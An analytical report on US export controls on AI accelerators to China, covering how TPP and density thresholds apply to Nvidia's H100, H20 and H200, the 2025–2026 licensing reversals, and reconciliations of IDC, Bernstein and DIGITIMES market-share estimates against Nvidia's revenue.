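Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Multiplying the operations per second on a data sheet by the bit length therefore gives the same result as the formula. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The die area includes all logic silicon made with modern, non-flat transistors, which in practice means the whole processor on any recent AI chip.

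For data-center chips, the combinations work out like this:

| TPP | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | License, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notify the government first |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notify the government first |
| Anything lower | – | No license under this rule |

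After a notification, the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale could go ahead without a license.

The density limit exists because a buyer can replace one big chip with several small ones. For example, three chips with a TPP of 1,700 each would together exceed 4,800, though each is far below that limit. But if each chip had 250 square millimeters of silicon, its density would be 6.8, so it would still need a license.

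BIS's stated concern had also changed since the year before. It was now mostly about large AI models, which BIS said could improve weapons design, automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyberattacks. BIS had also learned from press reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. The new rule required a license for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. BIS set no limit on companies that only rent computing power from a foreign owner, but asked for comments on the practice.

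In one of the 43 comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that Chinese and other foreign products would replace American ones. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls that put US companies at a disadvantage, and that it meant to keep its controls as focused as possible. Another commenter had asked for more notice, and BIS answered that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

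Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt below a TPP of 4,800 and need only a notification above it. Nvidia could therefore still sell gaming cards in China, and these can do AI work. Some Chinese companies took apart Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards and rebuilt them as AI accelerators, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. Nvidia later released a slightly slower version of that card for China.

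### Why the H100 fails and the H20 passes

Nvidia lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A footnote to Nvidia's data sheet explains that this figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and that the speed without it is half as high. The rule counts only the speed without sparsity, or 1,979 trillion. The processor measures 814 square millimeters, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GH100*. So for the H100:

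TPP = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

Its TPP is 3.3 times the limit of 4,800, and its density is more than three times the limit of 5.92. The 16-bit speed gives the same TPP because it is half the 8-bit speed and the numbers are twice as long.

The H20 has the same processor with much of it switched off. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its 8-bit speed as 296 trillion operations per second. For the H20:

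TPP = 296 × 8 = 2,368

Performance density = 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% below 2,400, the level at which Nvidia would have had to notify the government. Because the two numbers are so close, 296 trillion is probably the chip's speed without sparsity. Its density is below 3.2, so the other notification test doesn't apply either. Nvidia could ship the H20 to China without asking permission, as long as the buyer was not on a restricted list.

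Switching off parts of a large chip helps it pass the density test, because the idle silicon still counts as area. It is also wasteful, since Nvidia paid to manufacture a full-size H100 processor and sold about 15% of its arithmetic speed.

Soon after the 2023 rule, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* reported the specifications of the H20 and two smaller cards for China, the L20 and L2. It described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" and expected mass production within a month. That was too early for the H20, which TweakTown later reported would enter mass production in the second quarter of 2024.

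### A slow processor with fast memory

Neither TPP nor performance density takes any account of memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 better memory than the original H100.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second, without sparsity | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory speed | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

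The H20 has faster memory than the H100, which speeds up inference. With a model of 70 billion parameters at one byte each, the H20's memory allows about 57 tokens per second for a single user and the H100's about 48. SemiAnalysis put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 in language-model inference, close to the 19% difference in memory speed. Once the model is loaded, the H20 has 26 GB left for users' conversations and the H100 has 10 GB.

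The H20's advantage shrinks as more people use a card at once. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in this example, so the H20's arithmetic units can produce at most about 2,100 tokens per second in total. They reach that limit with 37 simultaneous users. The H100 overtakes the H20 at around 44 users and could reach about 14,000 tokens per second if the conversations fit in its memory. This estimate ignores the work of reading users' prompts, which requires a lot of arithmetic and also favors the H100. SemiAnalysis's result therefore holds for a lightly loaded card, and an operator with heavy traffic might well prefer the H100.

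The H20 is slow for training. At equal efficiency, a run that takes ten thousand H100s 18 days would take ten thousand H20s about four months. But the 2023 rule no longer limited the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia gave the H20 links of 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100's. A buyer with enough money and electricity could therefore join many H20s together to speed up training.

### April to August 2025: the H20 stopped and released

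On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to ship China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia, the government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The government acted by letter, as it had in August 2022, and did not change the published thresholds. The H20 was still acceptable by TPP and density, but those measures leave out memory speed and link speed, which the letter covered.

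The government granted no licenses for the next three months. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes a quiet reversal in July, when the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The license requirement stayed in place.

The US government issued the first licenses in August. In return, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. The arrangement was legally weak because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for license applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet put the requirement into a regulation. The arrangement raised little money because Beijing was discouraging purchases and Nvidia sold few H20s under the licenses.

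### The H200 rule of January 2026

Trump announced on December 8, 2025, that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for 25% of the sales, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. The H200 still needs a license, but applications for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second are now reviewed case by case instead of being presumptively denied.

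Nvidia (2023) lists the H200 with the same 8-bit speed as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832, and its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes per second. Both figures are well below the ceilings. The TPP ceiling seems to have been set to fit AMD's MI325X instead, because AMD rates that chip at about 2,615 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of roughly 20,900. The H200 also qualifies only because TPP leaves out sparsity. Nvidia's advertised speed includes sparsity and would give the H200 a TPP of 31,664, which is above the ceiling.

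For the first time, a published BIS limit on these chips covered memory speed. The limit was well above the speed that had led the government to stop H20 sales nine months earlier.

To get case-by-case review, an exporter has to meet a long list of conditions:

- The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
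- China's total, measured in TPP, may not exceed 50% of what the company has shipped of the same chip to customers in the United States.
- No military user or company on a US restricted list may take part in the deal or use the chips remotely.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and secure the building. If it rents out computing power, it may not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to users whom the license application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
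- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, on US soil, before it leaves.

The 50% cap depends on US sales up to the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, for example, it could send 500,000 to China. This limit grows slowly once US customers have moved on to newer chips.

The cap would also allow few if any exports of the H20, because it limits them to half of American sales and Nvidia designed that chip for China. The cap may not apply to the H20, however, since the chip needs a license under the letter of April 2025 and not under the published thresholds. Either way, Nvidia had less reason to pursue the H20 once the H200 was available.

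Trump imposed the 25% through a separate tariff the same week, and the rule does not mention it. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but Nvidia must bring the chips into the United States for testing before they go to China. The government can then charge a 25% import duty, which avoids the constitutional problem of taxing an export.

In a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of the bureau, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The argument is that American companies benefit if China builds on their products. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons BIS gave for its controls in 2022 and 2023, because the H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, has faster memory and is at least as useful for every military purpose BIS listed. The conditions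 on buyers are meant to address this problem, but they rely heavily on statements from the exporter and its customer.

Nvidia still could not sell its best chips to China. It had considered a reduced version of Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, for the Chinese market. Trump refused to allow this chip, the B30A, in trade talks, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP calculates that the B30A exceeds the US thresholds more than 18 times over. It appears to use the TPP threshold of 1,600, since it also puts the H100 at almost 10 times the threshold. The B30A's TPP would then be above 28,800, well over the new ceiling of 21,000. The January rule left all chips above that ceiling under a presumption of denial.

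### Licenses and deliveries in 2026

BIS expected the rule to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. Three people told The Information that Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

US approvals led to few deliveries. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported that Kessler told a congressional committee on July 14, 2026, that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". Levi Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026) reported that the number of licensed buyers was growing at the time, but deliveries remained negligible. Beijing also had to approve imports, so an American license was of little use on its own.

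According to IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. Given Kessler's statement, hardly any of them can have been legally exported H200s, so those exports contributed little to Nvidia's 34% share. Most of the accelerators must have been other models or chips that reached China without a license.

*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent had begun by August 21, with China approving imports case by case. The US licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. That is surprising because the January rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, though the government can make exceptions. IDC presumably won't count H200s that stay abroad as shipments in China, so even full use of the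 licenses might add little to Nvidia's share.

In November, attention turned to the license holders. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. The newspaper found that New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a company on a US blacklist. The rule bars blacklisted companies from taking part in a deal, but a company with ties to one may still qualify. If the report is right, either the checks on buyers missed the connection or the department knew of it and approved the license anyway.

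### What Nvidia could ship in 2025

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a license for only the first 14 weeks of 2025. After that, the main products it could sell to Chinese data centers without one were smaller cards such as the L20 and L2. The April letter did not affect these cards because they use ordinary graphics memory, which is much slower than HBM. In the third quarter Nvidia added the RTX Pro 6000D, a Blackwell card that also uses graphics memory. The limits apply to a chip's speed, not its generation, so they never covered all Blackwell chips.

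IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million cards in China in the first half of the year, when customers had every reason to order H20s while they could, and 990,000 in the second. The second-half number is harder to explain because Nvidia shipped few H20s under license in those months. IDC may have counted many small cards, or H20s that Nvidia had shipped before April and server makers delivered later. If they were mainly small cards, the cards behind Nvidia's 55% share for the year had less computing power than the same number of H20s would.

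| Quarter of 2025 | H20 | H100, H200 and top Blackwell chips | L20, L2 and similar cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | No license needed | Presumption of denial | No license needed |
| April–June | No license needed until April 9; then license required, none granted | Presumption of denial | No license needed |
| July–September | License required; first ones granted in August, for 15% of revenue | Presumption of denial | No license needed; RTX Pro 6000D added |
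| October–December | Licensed customers only | Presumption of denial; H200 sales promised on December 8 but not yet possible | No license needed |

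## Do other counts agree with IDC's?

In October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an interviewer from the trading firm Citadel Securities that the company was "100% out of China" and had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). IDC counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China that year, and its growth rates imply that about 990,000 of them shipped between July and December, so Huang and IDC can't both be right about the same set of products.

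Nvidia publishes no card counts, but it does report revenue, and in 2025 it gave investors separate figures for the H20.

### The H20 in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's fiscal 2026 ran from January 27, 2025, to January 25, 2026, so it nearly matches calendar 2025.

| Fiscal quarter | H20 sales in China | All sales to customers based in China |
|---|---|---|
| January 27 – April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $13.6 billion for these two quarters together |
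| April 28 – July 27 | None | (included above) |
| July 28 – October 26 | about $50 million | $3.0 billion |
| October 27 – January 25, 2026 | about $10 million | $3.1 billion |
| Whole year | about $4.7 billion | $19.7 billion |

All the H20 sales in the first quarter came before the license requirement of April 9. Nvidia (2025) reported that it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and for supplies it had already committed to buy. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said on Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the charge would have been larger if the company had not found other uses for some of the materials. She expected the company to lose about $8 billion more in H20 sales in the second quarter.

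Kress also said that the H20 had no market outside China, but in the next quarter Nvidia sold about $650 million worth to a customer elsewhere. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales that quarter to customers based in China. Licenses arrived in August, but on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress put H20 sales for the quarter at only about $50 million. She said that large orders "never materialized", which she blamed on geopolitics and growing competition in China. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) put total H20 revenue under the licenses at about $60 million.

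Nvidia's sales of all products to customers based in China, including Hong Kong, fell 21%, from $25.0 billion in fiscal 2025 to $19.7 billion in fiscal 2026, according to its *Segment Information* (2026). China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 19% to 9%, mostly because sales elsewhere grew quickly.

Nvidia's reported China revenue is a poor measure of the AI chips that entered the country. It includes gaming cards, networking equipment and chips for cars. Nvidia also assigns revenue by where the direct customer is headquartered, regardless of where the goods go. The China figure would therefore include a Chinese company's purchases for a data center in Malaysia but exclude a Taiwanese server maker's purchases for a customer in Shanghai.

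Until the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia assigned revenue by billing address instead. On that basis, its China revenue for fiscal 2025 was $17.1 billion, the figure still listed in Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region*. The switch to headquarters raised that figure by 46%, but the number of cards reaching China did not change.

### How many H20s the money could buy

The H20 sold for $10,000 to $12,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia To Launch Cheaper Blackwell AI Chip For China*, which carries a Reuters report. At those prices, Nvidia's H20 sales in China in fiscal 2026 come to between 390,000 and 470,000 cards.

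This leaves out most of January 2025, which belongs to the previous fiscal year. Between January 27 and April 9, Nvidia sold about $64 million of H20s a day. If it sold them at the same rate from January 1, the missing 26 days add about $1.7 billion:

H20 sales in calendar 2025 = $4.6 billion + $1.7 billion + $0.06 billion ≈ $6.3 billion

Number of H20s = $6.3 billion ÷ $10,000 to $12,000 ≈ 530,000 to 630,000

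The H20 therefore accounts for about a quarter of IDC's 2.2 million cards, which leaves roughly 1.6 million unexplained. A somewhat lower price wouldn't close the gap. If Nvidia received only $8,000 per card and distributors took the rest, the number of H20s would rise to about 790,000. Nvidia would have had to sell H20s for less than $3,000 each for them to make up all 2.2 million.

The mismatch is largest in the second half of the year. Revenue from licensed H20 sales since August accounts for 5,000 or 6,000 cards, while IDC's figures imply 990,000.

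### Cheaper Nvidia cards

Nvidia could still sell slower cards such as the L20 without a license, and some evidence suggests that Chinese data centers kept buying them. China provided a low single-digit percentage of Nvidia's data-center revenue even in the quarter when Nvidia sold no H20s there, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia stock is clear buying opportunity*. That revenue totaled $41.1 billion, so each percentage point was worth about $410 million. Some of China's spending would have been on networking equipment, but probably not all of it.

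Whether such sales can explain 1.6 million cards depends on price. At an average of $3,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cards would have cost $4.8 billion over the year. Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China, excluding the H20, was about $15 billion, which is enough to include them. Spread evenly, the cards would account for $1.2 billion a quarter, or 2.9% of data-center revenue in the quarter without H20s. That fits "low single-digit" only if cards made up nearly all of Nvidia's data-center sales to China.

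The average price can't have been much higher. Nvidia's total revenue from customers based in China was $6.0 billion in the second half of its fiscal year. If all of it had come from the 990,000 cards, they would have averaged $6,100 each. Reuters reported in 2025 that Nvidia planned to price its new Blackwell card for China at $6,500 to $8,000. Unless many of those reached China through server makers based elsewhere, they can't have been typical of IDC's count, and small inference cards would fit the revenue better.

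Another possibility is that IDC counted cards that Nvidia doesn't classify as data-center products. Nvidia reports RTX workstation cards under professional visualization and GeForce cards under gaming, but buyers can put either kind into a server. If IDC counted cards by where customers used them, some of its 2.2 million would appear in those parts of Nvidia's accounts. This might also help reconcile IDC's count with Nvidia's forecasts. On the November 2025 call, Kress said that Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no "Data Center compute" revenue from China, as had the previous forecast. Companies often leave doubtful sales out of forecasts, so actual sales may have been higher. But if Nvidia sold almost no data-center chips in China in those months, workstation cards, gaming cards and old stock would have to make up most of IDC's 990,000.

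IDC's count for the first half of 2026 is useful here because so few H20s and H200s were on sale. Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China by its February annual report, and in July a US official described exports as minimal. In August, Nvidia was still leaving Chinese data-center compute revenue out of its forecast. IDC still counted 678,000 Nvidia cards for the half-year, though 凤凰网 noted that it didn't specify the models.

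If the 678,000 were mostly cheaper cards, IDC was counting well over half a million of these per half-year. The unexplained 1.6 million for 2025 averages 800,000 per half-year, which is fairly close. The two IDC reports therefore seem consistent with each other, and both make sense if IDC includes large numbers of Nvidia's smaller cards. They would also look consistent if IDC had overestimated Nvidia's shipments by a similar amount each time.

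### H20s bought earlier

Server makers could have received H20s before April 2025 and delivered the finished servers months later. If IDC counts a card when its server ships, those cards would appear in its second-half figures even though Nvidia had already booked the sales.

This can help explain the 990,000, but it does much less to explain the annual total. An H20 that Nvidia sold in March and a server maker delivered in September counts toward 2025 on either date, and the estimate of 530,000 to 630,000 already includes it. Only stock left from before 2025 would raise the total. To fill the gap, server makers would have needed to start the year with about 1.6 million H20s, worth $16 billion to $19 billion. Nvidia's revenue from customers based in China was $25.0 billion for all products in the whole previous fiscal year. Companies short of computing power are unlikely to have left most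 of a year's purchases in warehouses.

A smaller stock is likely, since customers had good reason to order early. If server makers bought 175,000 H20s before April and delivered them after June, Nvidia's other cards would come to about 800,000 in each half of 2025. Without that delay, they would have risen from roughly 640,000 in the first half to nearly a million in the second, for no obvious reason.

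### Sales outside the rules

Some Nvidia chips reach China without the required license. A company elsewhere buys them and someone moves them across the border. Nvidia records the revenue under the first buyer's country, so its China revenue can't show how many chips arrive this way.

Nvidia has tried to dispel suspicion about its Singapore and Taiwan sales. Kress said in May 2025 that US-based customers had placed over 99% of the orders for H100s, H200s and Blackwell data-center chips billed to Singapore. Nvidia attributed 76% of its fiscal 2026 data-center revenue from Taiwan-based companies to end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24%, which could be as much as $10 billion, includes legal sales to Taiwan itself and many other countries. These figures are based on what Nvidia knows about its customers, not on tracing where each chip ended up.

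Unlicensed chips may account for a small part of the gap, but they are still unlikely to fill most of it. Even at the H20's price, 1.6 million of them would cost at least $16 billion, about a tenth of Nvidia's worldwide revenue from data-center processors in fiscal 2026, and the chips people smuggle are faster and more expensive than the H20. IDC would also have to find these chips to count them, and the people involved have good reason to keep quiet.

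### What Huang meant by zero

Huang's statement that Nvidia was "100% out of China" was not literally true. Customers based in China spent $3.0 billion on Nvidia products in the quarter when he said it, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025).

Huang seems to have been talking about the chips companies use for large AI models. In May 2025 he told investors that the H20 ban "ended our Hopper Data Center business in China". The Hopper generation includes the H100, H200 and H20. He also described a $50 billion Chinese market as "effectively closed" to American companies, although he had said at a news conference earlier that month that Nvidia's share was 50%. The two statements are consistent if the 50% referred to recent sales and "effectively closed" referred to what Nvidia could sell from then on.

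On this reading, a share of zero is about right. Nvidia sold $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October, or roughly 4,000 to 5,000 cards. IDC's figures imply total shipments of about a million cards per quarter in the second half of 2025, so H20s sold under license made up less than 0.5% of the market.

Huang was also describing Nvidia's position in October, whereas IDC's 55% covers a year that began with more than three months of unrestricted H20 sales. But timing alone doesn't explain the gap, because Nvidia's share was still about 47% in the second half by IDC's figures. IDC must have counted products that Huang left out, or overestimated Nvidia's shipments.

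The narrower market also suited Huang's argument against the export controls. He said in the same interview that Nvidia left China out of all its forecasts and that any sales there would be "a bonus".

### Bernstein's estimates

The research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market at 66% in 2024. IDC reportedly gave Chinese vendors 30% that year, so if AMD had 4%, as it did in 2025, Nvidia's share in IDC's count would also be 66%.

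TipRanks' *Nvidia’s China AI Chip Market Share Will ‘Fall to 54%,’ Says Bernstein* reports a forecast for 2025 that is one point below IDC's 55%. This agreement is no evidence that either number is right, because Bernstein made the forecast when it expected Nvidia to resume H20 sales in China, and those sales came to almost nothing. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) was still quoting the forecast in December.

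Bernstein seems to have since lowered its estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share. MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse* gives Nvidia roughly 40%, about level with Huawei. MarketScale is not a strong source, but Levi Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market* also draws on Bernstein and puts the two companies level. IDC's count puts Nvidia far ahead of Huawei.

It is unclear from these accounts whether Bernstein measures market share by number of cards or by money. Measuring by money, or counting only powerful chips, would give less weight to small Nvidia cards. Either method could bring Nvidia's share down to 40% even if Bernstein and IDC agreed on how many cards it shipped.

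TMTPost reported that Bernstein forecast 2026 market shares of 8% for Nvidia, about 50% for Huawei and 12% for AMD. That leaves about 80% for all Chinese vendors, including Huawei, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia China market share to drastically decrease* gives the same figure. Under IDC's definition, Nvidia's share is already set to be higher than 8%. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in the first half of the year. Even if it shipped none after June, that would be 14% of the roughly 4.8 million cards IDC expects for all of 2026. For Nvidia's share to fall to 8%, vendors would have to ship about 8.5 million cards in China this year, more than double the 2025 total.

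The 8% could still turn out to be right for high-end chips, where Nvidia's legal sales have been tiny. But it doesn't measure the same thing as IDC's 34%, and comparing the two directly would suggest a collapse in Nvidia's share within months that neither firm has reported.

### DIGITIMES and the high-end market

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm, counts only what it calls high-end cloud AI accelerators. Its *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that Chinese vendors will ship 2.123 million of them in 2026, 136% more than in 2025. That implies about 900,000 in 2025 (2.123 million ÷ 2.36), a little over half of IDC's 1.65 million.

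The definition could explain the difference if about 750,000 of the Chinese cards in IDC's count, such as small inference cards, were too weak to meet DIGITIMES's threshold. The public abstract does not give that threshold, so readers would have to buy the report to check.

The two firms' figures are closer for 2026. IDC's published shares imply that Chinese vendors shipped about 1.25 million cards in the first half, if AMD kept its 4%. That is a rate of 2.5 million a year, and DIGITIMES's forecast is only 15% lower. But at that rate, Chinese shipments would grow by about 50% in 2026 by IDC's count, while DIGITIMES forecasts 136%. Different definitions can explain this gap too, provided that Chinese vendors are moving quickly from small cards to large ones. Otherwise, DIGITIMES's estimate for 2025 is too low or its forecast for 2026 is too high.

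A common mistake would be to combine DIGITIMES's 900,000 with IDC's figures for Nvidia and AMD, which would raise Nvidia's share for 2025 to 67%. This removes the small Chinese cards and keeps the small American ones. A fairer comparison counts only H20s for Nvidia:

| | Cards in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's H20s, estimated from revenue | 530,000 to 630,000 |
| Chinese high-end accelerators, implied by DIGITIMES | about 900,000 |
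| AMD, depending on how many of its cards are high-end | 0 to 160,000 |
| **Nvidia's share** | **33% to 41%** |

This estimate is rough because it combines two firms' data with a price from press reports and leaves out any unlicensed chips. It is close to Bernstein's later figure of about 40%, though that may be a coincidence. If it is roughly right, Chinese vendors together outsold Nvidia in high-end accelerators in 2025, while Nvidia kept its majority in IDC's broader market by selling cheaper cards.

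### The US estimate of Huawei's output

Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. IDC later counted 812,000 Huawei cards, about four times as many.

Part of the difference may be because Kessler was describing production capacity in 2025, while IDC counted shipments, which can include chips made in earlier years. Kessler may also have meant only Huawei's most advanced chips. He was making a forecast halfway through the year, and as the official responsible for the controls, he had some reason to prefer a low number.

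It is hard to get from 200,000 to 812,000 this way, though. If Kessler's 200,000 were dies rather than cards, the conflict is worse, because some Huawei cards need two dies. DIGITIMES's narrower count doesn't support Kessler's figure either. DIGITIMES expects Huawei to have more than half of the Chinese market in 2026, and if Huawei also made half of the 900,000 high-end Chinese accelerators in 2025, it shipped about 450,000.

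So either Kessler's estimate was too low or IDC's is too high, unless Huawei had a very large stock of finished chips. If IDC's count included 200,000 Huawei cards rather than 812,000 and was otherwise unchanged, Nvidia's share for 2025 would be 65% instead of 55%.

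## How has the Chinese government pushed data centers toward domestic chips?

Beijing has pushed data centers toward domestic chips through local targets, lists of approved suppliers, cheap electricity, private instructions to companies and, in 2026, its own approval process for imports. It does not appear to have published any general ban on Nvidia's chips. Most of what outsiders know about these measures comes from unnamed sources, and Chinese regulators have rarely confirmed or denied the reports. Nearly all the national measures date from the end of July 2025 or later. By then Nvidia had shipped more than half of the 2.2 million cards that IDC counted for the year.

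### State buyers and local targets

The government has the most direct influence over data centers that it pays for or whose owners it controls, and it was using that influence before 2025. The state-owned telecom company China Mobile invited bids for more than 9,200 servers with Huawei's Ascend chips, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained*, which summarizes two Chinese magazine articles from November 2024. At four to eight chips per server, those servers would hold between 36,000 and 74,000 chips. The higher number is about 9% of what Huawei shipped in 2025.

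Energy permits gave private developers a reason to choose Huawei too. ChinaTalk reports that by late 2024 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, had stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers. Projects in one of eight designated regions could get an exception if they used Huawei chips. A developer who chose Nvidia might therefore be unable to build a data center, regardless of how the two companies' prices compared.

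Shanghai's March 2024 guidelines call for "adoption of domestic computing and storage chips" above 50% in the city's intelligent computing centers by 2025, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by PC Gamer. If memory chips and ordinary processors count toward the 50%, a center could meet the target even if Chinese vendors supplied fewer than half of its accelerators.

It is doubtful whether the 50% requirement ever became a national rule. The South China Morning Post reported in August 2025 that it had, but cited only one industry adviser. Tom's Hardware later reported, without that caveat, that Beijing had introduced the requirement that month. Without a published text or a second source, the national rule remains unconfirmed.

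For the rest of the country, the best description of 2025 comes from Reuters' story on IDC's figures, which said that local governments were speeding up work on intelligent computing centers and that many of these projects carried "implicit directives" to "buy Chinese" (Khaleej Times ran the same text). The phrase is vague, and an implicit directive leaves no document to check. It could be a hint from an official who approves the budget, or a tender whose technical specifications only Ascend servers meet. Reuters gave no number of projects, so its story doesn't show how many of the 1.65 million Chinese cards went to them.

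Government pressure to buy domestic chips can raise shipments more than it raises use, and IDC's count includes cards that are not being used. The magazine *Caijing*, one of ChinaTalk's two sources, found that idle capacity was worst in data centers run by state telecom companies and local governments, partly because they used domestic chips that were "usable" but not yet "good to use".

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology had added AI processors from Huawei and Cambricon to an official procurement list for the first time. Government agencies and state-owned companies use such lists to decide which products they may or should buy, so being listed gives a vendor access to customers that are otherwise hard to reach. Purchasing departments need time to act on a new list, so this one can hardly have affected shipments before 2026.

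### The dispute over the H20's security

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for someone other than the owner to access or control a device. The summons was the clearest official action against an Nvidia chip, and it came in the same month that the US government told Nvidia it could resume H20 sales.

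*China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives the regulator's reasons for the summons. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) said that some US lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry "tracking and positioning" functions, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The CAC said it aimed to protect the network and data security of Chinese users.

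These reasons concern what Nvidia could build or might have to build. The statement did not identify any flaw found in an H20. Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors and don't let anyone access or control them remotely, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). Neither side offered technical evidence in these statements.

Still, the worry had some basis in American policy. A bill in Congress would have required location checks on controlled chips, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring the same idea to catch smuggling. A location check gives much less control than a remote off switch, but a Chinese company planning to run its cards for five years might reasonably wonder what a later software update would add. On July 21, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned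 that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors and suggested using domestic chips for the most sensitive posts.

National pride probably also played a part. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese skepticism about the H20 rose sharply after two members of Trump's cabinet called it an outdated chip whose sale would slow Huawei's growth. In a rare official denial, China's commerce ministry said that Washington had not released the H20 at China's request. The denial did not cover China's own measures.

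A summons is not a legal penalty, and fines for the violations the regulator might have found are capped at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), the price of six or seven H20s. A formal cybersecurity review was a greater threat to sales. The CAC opened one on the American memory maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and announced seven weeks later that Micron had failed. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other companies became cautious about buying them.

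The CAC had not opened such a review of Nvidia when it issued the summons. But a company about to spend $100 million or more on 10,000 H20s now had to consider that regulators might tell it to stop using them after delivery. Even a buyer that thought the security claim was wrong had a reason to wait.

### Instructions to the internet companies

Over the following weeks the authorities became more direct. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on August 12, citing unnamed sources, that officials had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The notices advised most strongly against using it for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private companies. A company could read this as leaving some room to use H20s for ordinary commercial services.

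The government went further with the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's newer card for China. In mid-September the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the card and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had said they would buy tens of thousands. Free Malaysia Today's *China tells tech firms to stop buying Nvidia’s AI chips* (2025) notes that China had accused Nvidia of breaking its antitrust law a few days earlier. It also describes demand for the card as lukewarm, so the instruction may have cost Nvidia less than the headlines implied.

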